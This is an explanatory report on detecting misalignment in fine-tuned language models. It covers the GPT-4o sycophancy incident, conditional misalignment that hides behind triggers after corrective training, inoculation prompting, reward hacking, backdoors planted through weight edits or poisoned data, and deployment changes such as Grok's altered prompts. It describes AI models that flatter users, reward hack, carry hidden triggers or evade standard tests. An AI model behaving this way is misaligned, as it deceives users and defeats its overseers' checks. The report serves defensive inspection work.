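OpenAI had a similar problem with a live product used by hundreds of millions of people. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had run several kinds of checks before the release:

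| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit concern |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that research into release tests. It weighed the experts' unease about the update against the good results elsewhere and released it.

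Staff then watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

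The user trial was unlikely to reveal this because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in a trial. OpenAI's staff could recognise bad answers but had not tested for them. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial results look good.

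### What to record and inspect

Before training starts, the person responsible should store the reference model and an exact copy of the training data. They should also record where each part of the data came from, who or what wrote the answers, and roughly how many are wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared in tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. If the inspector has access to the model's activations and a suitable sparse autoencoder, tracking such features can give an earlier warning than testing the model's answers.

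The record should also include the form of the data, because misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice. Differences in answer length can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first misaligned a model with risky financial advice, then retrained it on safe advice. More risky advice then seemed to have no effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the risky advice misaligned the model again.

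The inspector should then describe what the examples teach without mentioning their subject, and look for settings where the same behaviour would be wrong. Suppose the logistics firm's code leaves out access checks because only a few trusted staff on a closed network can run it. The examples are fine on that network, but they teach the model to leave out access checks, which would be dangerous in a system open to customers. The firm should write test tasks for that kind of system before it trains the model.

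During training, the firm should log the learning rate, the random seed, the number of steps and the training error, and save checkpoints regularly so that it can return to an earlier one. It should test the reference model and each checkpoint with the same questions. If it has the resources for a second run, it can train another model on good answers to the same prompts to measure how much of any change comes from fine-tuning in general. When an update combines several changes, the firm has to test the combination as well as each part.

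The test questions should cover several kinds of misbehaviour and include subjects far from the training data. Some questions on those distant subjects should have the same form as the training examples, because a question on a different subject can still produce similar activations. An inspector with access to the reference model's activations can rank possible test questions by how close their activations are to those of the training prompts, and try the closest on each subject first. However, Li and colleagues found that rewording a question, or adding a few random characters at the end, could change how harmful the answer was, and that the distance between activations did not reliably predict those changes. Each question therefore needs several wordings.

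Most of the questions should also be harmless. Rao and colleagues studied models that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, and a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment in them.

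## Corrective training that leaves failures standard tests miss

A firm that finds its fine-tuned model misbehaving will usually try to correct it through training. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and including a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour in the training data. All three reduced misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions for emergent misalignment, often to almost nothing. Some of the misalignment came back when the researchers added cues from the training data to the questions.

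They call this *conditional misalignment*, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains certain cues, called *triggers*. When a trigger is present, the misbehaviour can be as broad as in other cases of emergent misalignment.

### Mixing good examples with bad ones

The experiment with poisonous fish recipes tested mixing. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about other subjects besides the fishing trip. The rates were 4.3% for making money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for a seafood dinner party. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these two questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The problem was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions with only 10% poisonous recipes, so a standard test could have caught it.

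Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data makes the model behave worse in general and also ties bad behaviour to particular contexts. In the recipe data, a general tendency to poison people would fit the fish recipes but increase the error on all the others, while a tendency to poison people only when fish is involved fits every example. Good data therefore counteracts the general effect much more than the contextual one.

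This can happen even when the good and bad examples don't resemble each other. The team also trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then tested them with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions were still about wishes, boredom or an annoying husband. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under this prompt. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

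Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90% insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found a rate of about 20% in GPT-4o after training on insecure code alone, so replacing a tenth of the data with good chat made the model look almost normal. An inspector can therefore infer very little from a low score on the standard questions about how much bad data went into the model.

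Some questions did not follow the overall trend. When asked what it would wish for under the coding prompt, GPT-4o had the highest misalignment rate at an intermediate mix, so removing some of the bad data could make answers to a particular question worse. Triggers can also be phrases that ordinary users write. After DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mixture containing bad security advice, adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to the questions led to misaligned answers.

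Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared safeguards for companies that let customers fine-tune models through an online service. The most effective was a refined form of mixing that selects general examples an aligned model is likely to produce and a misaligned model is not. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this method still relies on mixing and so may hide misalignment in the same way.

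### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can't change the original mixture. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this situation by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

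This remedy removed most of the problem. GPT-4o trained on the 90% mixture had a rate of 25.0% under the same coding prompt. If training on insecure code alone would have produced at least that rate, the later training cut it by at least 98%. The tenfold difference is based on very few answers. Three models each answered eight questions 100 times, for a total of 2,400 answers. The 0.41% rate is therefore about 10 answers, compared with about one without the coding prompt.

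About 90% of the remaining failures were hidden, but very few failures remained. A rate of 0.41% could still matter in a coding product with millions of users, although ordinary requests would probably produce less misalignment than these eight questions. More good data may not eliminate these failures, since DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some misaligned answers under the coding prompt after training on about 43,000 examples.

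### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompts in the training data but keeps the bad answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of training data that contains code written to cheat on tests. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", and omits it when the model is in use.

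The usual measure of training error helps explain why this works. The error on an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6, and training will change the weights a lot to reduce it. If an instruction to misbehave has already raised the probability to 0.9, the error is only 0.1, so training will change the weights much less. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, likewise suggest that the prompt narrows the gap between how the model behaves and what the training data shows. They also warn that inoculated models might learn to show the bad trait only when a trigger is present.

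Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The trained model then gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Misaligned answers also returned when the researchers reused the training prompt, but this is weak evidence of a hidden problem because that prompt asks for malice.

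Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can be a trigger. In another experiment, the team trained models on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question was formatted like those 90. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates.

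Inoculation explains only part of this pattern. "When roleplaying, be funny!" was a strong trigger in some inoculated models, but it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had never been inoculated. With a second inoculation prompt, which mentioned well-known people of the 20th century, only the prompt itself and close paraphrases brought the persona back. The range of triggers therefore depends heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt, and a developer can't assume that it will be narrow.

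*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the odd triggers. The researchers inoculated Qwen models with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested them with many other system prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and compared them with the average activations for the inoculated training examples.

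Prompts that produced similar activations tended to be stronger triggers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The correlations for text similarity were only 0.67 and 0.51. This would explain how two prompts with opposite meanings can have the same effect, although Kwon and colleagues caution that a correlation does not establish the cause. An inspector could therefore use activations to rank system prompts as well as test questions.

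Making the trigger weaker may also weaken the protection. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* tested rewording the inoculation prompt so that the model would depend less on its exact wording. Both the good and the bad behaviour learned in training then carried over more to normal use.

### Using the model's own answers and reasoning

If inoculation works by leaving less to learn, it should work better when the training answers are ones the model would have given anyway. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and trained them on the results with the instruction still in place. They discarded some answers by an arbitrary rule, such as any that contained a word beginning with "a", because otherwise the model would have had almost nothing to learn. Other copies trained on a different model's wrong answers.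 The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the standard questions when the cue from training was present:

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

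In the last row, the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a course, and the cue was a similar classroom request. Repeating that experiment with a different method of generating the code gave 7.3% and 0.05%. Qwen3-32B benefited in one other trivia experiment, in which the rule for discarding answers made the other model's answers less like its own. The rate was 11.5% with the other model's answers and 2.3% with its own.

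The team also sorted wrong answers from five models by how probable they were under the model being trained. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 0.2% after training on the most probable answers and 8.7% after training on the second least probable group. This supports the idea that inoculation leaves more misalignment when the model has more to learn, but the results for Qwen3-32B show that training on a model's own answers does not reliably solve the problem.

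Written reasoning helped too, roughly halving the rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 3.1% after training on answers that came with Qwen3-32B's reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed. Training on a different set of short answers from Qwen3-32B gave a rate of 18.4%. Those answers were at most eight words long, while the answers in the other set were at least 20, so something about the data other than reasoning accounts for the difference between 18.4% and 6.3%.

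### Evidence from reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar problem in a more realistic setting in 2025. MacDiarmid's team used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which models could *reward hack*, meaning get a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading without solving the task. Models that learned to do so became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model takes actions to carry out tasks.

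MacDiarmid and colleagues called this *context-dependent misalignment*. Much more misalignment remained than the 0.41% in GPT-4o, and agentic work in general triggers it. An inspector could guess that trigger far more easily than an odd system prompt, but a customer who uses the model as an agent would also encounter the misalignment constantly.

The Anthropic team found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues give several reasons why it might work better in Anthropic's setting. Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs and reasoned throughout, and reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. Anthropic's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they did not measure how the models behave when the prompt is used again.

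Attempts to repeat these results on open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute consistently got models to reward hack, but the broader misalignment varied from model to model. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and inoculated runs had the highest misalignment rates on two of the tests. The researchers made only one run per prompt, with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and five runs per condition. Their inoculated models that reward hacked were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to reward hack.

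Jose and Stastny also asked whether a developer could protect a model before someone else trains it. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful. When asked, the model agreed with this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37–0.55) than models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25–0.36). A supervisor who relied on what the model said about reward hacking would have expected it to be less misaligned.

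### Newer remedies

Several later methods try to prevent bad behaviour from becoming tied to a context. *ContextLift* (2026) first reproduced conditional misalignment after mixing in general safety data. It then added safety examples containing context sentences from the training data, so that the model also saw good behaviour in those contexts. Misalignment under everyday cues fell to 1.6% or less, compared with 22–59% when the same safety examples were repeated without the context sentences. Some misalignment remained when the cue implied a request about the subject of the bad data.

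In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use inoculation only for examples that may be bad. They pair a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeat them, so that 5% of the data makes up 25% of the training. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced bad behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it, and kept more of the desired behaviour than ordinary inoculation. Average bad behaviour across those prompts was still higher than after training on clean data alone, and the models still misbehaved when asked to.

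Developers can also replace the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter that already produces the bad behaviour, attaching it during training and removing it afterwards. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports fewer unexpected triggers with adapters than with inoculation prompts in three set-ups. But the adapters also suppressed some of the desired behaviour, and triggers related to the subject of the training data may persist.

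### Untested cases and cases nobody can judge

In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o graded the answers, including those of the newer GPT-4.1. A supervisor no stronger than the model could therefore recognise the failures once someone asked questions that exposed them. The results are evidence about failures that go unnoticed because nobody tests for them, rather than because the supervisor lacks the knowledge to judge the answers.

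Corrective training could produce the same pattern there, although none of these studies tested it. Suppose the logistics firm removes every training example in which its reviewers find a missing access check. The reviewers can find the flaw in short programs but not in very large ones, so all the bad examples that remain are very large programs. Removing the others links missing checks to program size, which then has the same role as fish in the recipe data. A model can fit the remaining examples by leaving out checks only in very large programs.

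The newer remedies depend on the same judgement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put bad examples into the clean set, bad behaviour under ordinary prompts increased substantially, whereas treating clean examples as bad had little effect. If the firm uses their method, it should keep any program that its reviewers can't assess out of the clean set. A specialist would still need to check some large programs for inclusion, because otherwise the clean set would contain only short ones.

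## Tampering with weights or training data, and checking for it

Someone who tampers with a model can plant a behaviour and choose what triggers it. Security researchers call this kind of planted behaviour a *backdoor*. A developer who fine-tunes or repairs a model usually means no harm, and any triggers the model acquires come from cues that happened to be in the training data.

### Who could tamper with a model

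Anyone who can alter a model's stored weights before it is deployed could plant a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists insiders, attackers with a stolen account or access to the systems that build the model, and people who publish modified copies on public hubs. A supplier of training data could plant a backdoor without access to the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets, like poisoned models, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's programs.

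Modified copies are very common. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted more than 9,000 models on the hub Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. They all differ from their originals, so a user can't treat a difference as a sign of tampering.

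In experiments, researchers have planted triggered behaviour in models with very small weight edits and with small amounts of poisoned training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft used weight edits in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). An AI coding agent had found the underlying weakness in February 2026, and the researchers warn that these agents make such attacks easier to build.

As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen any attacker use its technique. This is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

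### Why a deliberate change can avoid the tests

A tamperer can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to include, such as a future date or the name of one customer's server, so that the tests don't cover nearly all of the resulting failures. When a trigger arises by accident, an inspector who has the training data can at least guess which cues to try. For example, if the model was trained on poisonous fish recipes, the inspector can try prompts about fish. This is harder with a planted trigger because it may be unrelated to anything the inspector knows about.

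Ordinary tests showed little wrong with the models that Zeng and colleagues edited. One original model completed 41 of 88 tasks in a test of agents, and its two edited versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a gap of four tasks could easily be due to chance. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the original was right 62% of the time and the edited versions 58% and 60%.

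Cruder backdoors are easier to notice, so ordinary testing is still useful against a careless tamperer. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with planted triggers. The backdoored models' accuracy on a truthfulness test differed from that of models fine-tuned on clean data by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Ordinary attempts to get harmful answers also succeeded more often on the backdoored models.

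A tamperer who knows what the supervisor cannot judge may not need an unusual trigger. If someone had deliberately made the logistics firm's model leave out access checks in very large programs, the firm's reviewers would miss the omission, just as they would if it were accidental.

### Hashes, signatures and a stored original

The first check is whether the file is the one the supervisor approved. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A firm can record the hash when it approves a model and recalculate it before each use, and if the two match, the file has not changed.

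This works only if the tamperer can't replace the recorded hash as well. A *digital signature* reduces that risk. The producer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to verify who signed it. An attacker would then need the signing key as well as access to the model.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of every file's hash. The verifier recalculates all the hashes and rejects the model if any differs.

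If an insider alters a model after training but before publication, a signature made at publication will be valid for the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign models as early as possible, and users to verify them both after downloading and just before loading. An encrypted connection can't replace signing and verification because it protects the file only during transfer, as Sharif points out in a draft technical standard.

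Some large distributors already sign models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the same signing standard is part of Kaggle, Google's model hub.

A matching hash does not show that the original model was sound. If poisoned data planted a backdoor before anyone signed the model, every exact copy contains the backdoor and passes the check. Copies also pass if the original misbehaves by accident in cases the supervisor never checked. A producer can attach signed statements to a model, such as its score on a safety test, but the signature shows only that the producer made the statement.

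A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since legitimate fine-tuning changes the hash too. Each authorised change therefore needs a new hash, a new signature and a record of the version it started from. The firm also has to keep the original file, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

Training data needs the same treatment before training starts. Hughes and colleagues warn that an attacker may delete the bad examples after training, leaving nothing for a later inspector to find. Even reading a complete copy of the data may not be enough. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that a model trained on another model's answers can inherit that model's unwanted traits even after someone filters out the examples that obviously show them. Their method identified the planted trait in a poisoned test dataset without labelled examples of the trait.

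### Quantized copies

Signatures normally cover the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantized copy that someone else made. Whoever made the copy can sign it, which shows where it came from but not that it is a faithful version of the original. To check that, another person has to quantize the original in the same way and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in a popular format. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization with confidence. They lacked a record of the software environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, which can affect how weights are rounded. The file format has no field for this information.

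The zero is due more to poor records than to any technical barrier. For four of these repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two settings that the publishers had omitted. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with a negligible loss of quality.

Accepting a near match instead could let tampering go undetected. Liu and Tsai estimate that benign differences between environments could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. Their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit. A firm can avoid the problem by downloading the signed full-precision model, quantizing it in-house and recording the hash of the result.

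### Comparison with the declared base model

When a model legitimately differs from its original, the inspector has to look at how it differs. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each model with its *declared base*, meaning the model its publisher says it came from. They note that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, whereas implanted edits change a few weight vectors by a lot. A weight vector here is a row or column of a weight matrix, and the inspector can calculate its relative change:

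relative change = ‖w_new − w_base‖ ÷ ‖w_base‖

Suppose a layer has 10,000 weight vectors. Fine-tuning changes each of them by about 1% of its length, so the average change is about 1%. A tamperer changes ten vectors by 100% and leaves the rest alone, so the average change is only 0.1%. An inspector who compared averages would conclude that the tampered model was closer to its base than the fine-tuned one. Comparing the largest changes is more useful, because the largest change is 100% in the tampered model and only about 1% in the fine-tuned one.

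*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security team advises making this comparison between a model and its base before the model goes into use and after each update. The inspector should get the base from its original publisher and verify its signature, because the publisher of a tampered copy could also supply a tampered base.

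The size of the weight changes is a much weaker clue when the attacker poisoned the training data. Poisoned examples affect the weights through the same gradient steps as harmless ones, so there is no reason to expect a few isolated, large changes. The inspector then has to find out what the changes do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron (one of the network's processing units) in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, including backdoors, that researchers had deliberately trained into the models.

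Inspectors can examine a model's weights without its training data, which is an advantage because publishers of open models often keep that data private. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also argues that inspectors cannot rely on any substitute dataset, however large and varied, to contain the inputs that would reveal an unknown backdoor.

### Scanning without an original

Sometimes there is no trusted original to compare a model with, because the publisher names no base model or the base itself is suspect. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify unusual weight edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, giving each agent up to two hours per model but no original and no information about where to look.

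The team also used what the agents had noticed, together with its own knowledge of the edits, to build an automatic detector. It combines five measures of how unusual a model's weights are. The team trained it on about two-thirds of the models and tested it on the rest:

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 91.4% (32 of 35) | 9.7% (3 of 31) |
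| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% (83 of 114) | 1.0% (1 of 103) |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% (64 of 114) | 1.9% (2 of 103) |

The two agents failed in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared 41% of the edited models clean. GPT-6 Astra never made that mistake, but it reached no decision on 99% of the clean models and 27% of the edited ones. When Astra reaches no decision, the inspector still does not know whether the model is safe.

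The detector's results are probably optimistic. All the edited models came from one family of edits to three base models, and versions of the same base could appear in both the training and test sets. Three of the detector's five measures came from knowing how the team had made the edits. With only the other two, which came from the agents' observations, the detector still flagged 91.4% of edited models, but also 32.3% of clean ones. Even the 9.7% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because three false alarms among 31 clean test models are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

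### How many alarms would be real

How likely a flag is to be correct depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 models and someone has edited 1 in 1,000 of them. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited models and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of models that someone has edited, *t* the share of edited models that the detector flags and *f* the share of clean models that it flags, then:

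share of flags that are right = *pt* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it differs from one situation to another. With the detector's measured rates, the same flag can mean very different things:

| Chance of an edit before the scan | Chance of an edit after a flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |

The last row might describe a firm that knows an intruder reached its model storage, or one that can't explain why its model no longer matches its recorded hash. A hub that scans everything it hosts is closer to the first row, and removing every model the detector flagged would greatly harm honest publishers.

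A hub could use the detector to choose which models to audit with Astra, which takes far longer but produced fewer false alarms. If Astra audited only the 9,780 or so flagged models, and the two methods' errors were independent, it would flag about 67 edited models and 94 clean ones. About two in five flags would then be correct, but a third of the edited models would be missed. Independence is doubtful because both methods examine the same weights, and Astra's false alarm rate was estimated from a single clean model. For models that are still flagged, comparison with the original is the better next step if the original is available.

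A clean result is also informative, but only about the kind of edit the detector can recognise. In the hub example, about 9 of the roughly 90,200 models the detector did not flag would be edited, or about 1 in 10,000. A backdoor planted through poisoned data might leave none of the patterns the detector measures. Pogorelec quotes a Microsoft blog post in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

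### Finding the trigger and switching it off

Once a scan raises suspicion, the inspector will want to know what the model does and when. Hughes and colleagues found it much easier to tell that something was odd about a model than to find its trigger. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Two others never did, though they found different inputs that produced the harmful behaviour. A separate scan through thousands of words and word fragments often found the trigger, but it also found many other inputs that had the same effect.

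The test was easier than a real investigation because the inspector already knew which harmful behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues expect many false alarms when the inspector doesn't know this. A model that answers in Spanish when told to has, in a sense, a trigger for Spanish, and an inspector would have to distinguish many harmless triggers like this from a harmful one. Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known harmful action, and looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, rather than by exact wording. They succeeded with simple planted examples but failed in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues conclude that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

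More safety training is not a reliable way to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger. Anthropic tried several forms of it on models with planted triggers and, as Microsoft notes, failed to remove the backdoor behaviour.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues reported on another approach, steering the model's activations, which they tried on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters each. They chose a direction using six questions that Anthropic had published for building a *probe*, a simple classifier used to look for signs of a backdoor in a model's activations. Steering along that direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking the models.

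A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers. An owner who checked this repair with such a test could end up with a model that still had its backdoor and gave worse written answers.

Wang and colleagues had more success with steering against emergent misalignment, possibly because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions, so researchers can see which activations accompany it. A backdoor may leave little to measure until its trigger appears. An owner who strongly suspects a backdoor is therefore better off restoring a stored original than trying to repair the model, provided that the original has a verified hash and predates the suspected tampering.

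## Changes at deployment, and detecting them from outputs

A matching hash shows that a model file is the one the supervisor approved, but users can still start getting different answers from it. What the model writes next depends on more than its weights:

next token ~ P(token | context; weights, serving settings)

The *context* is all the text the model reads before it answers, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. The *serving settings* determine how the software runs the model, including how precisely it stores numbers and how it picks each token from the model's probabilities. An operator can change either within minutes.

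| What changes | How it can alter the answers |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds or removes instructions that apply to every conversation |
| Tools | Put new text into the context, such as search results, and let the model take actions |
| Stored memory | Brings notes from earlier work into the context, or takes them away |
| Routing | Sends some requests to another model or to a server with other settings |
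| Serving software | Changes the arithmetic or the choice of the next token |
| Quantization | Rounds the weights, or the intermediate results the model keeps while it writes |

Suppose the logistics firm connects its coding model to an internal wiki, where one page explains that programs on the closed network need no access checks. If the model finds that page while writing a program for customers, it may leave the checks out of that program too, even though nobody has changed the weights or the system prompt.

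### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. Three times in 2025, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on altered instructions. In February, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

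On 14 May, someone bypassed xAI's review process and changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had restored outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Staff looked for the cause by *ablation*, removing parts of the prompt and testing what changed. One line they blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically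 correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it responded to threads full of hate speech with more hate speech. Test questions without such a thread might have revealed much less, although Grok also made some of these remarks unprompted.

People outside the company had little chance of working this out. In its first statement, reported by CBS News, xAI mentioned improving the model's training, and Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes an earlier case in April, when Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning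 or some other control. A published prompt is useful, but outsiders still need a way to check whether the service behaves as it did before.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Main fix |
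|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Very unlikely tokens became probable, such as Thai words in English answers | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4–12 September |

The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

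Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fault was also hard to detect because it affected a small share of requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a 500-question test contains about four affected answers, and even if all four are wrong, the score drops by less than one percentage point. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

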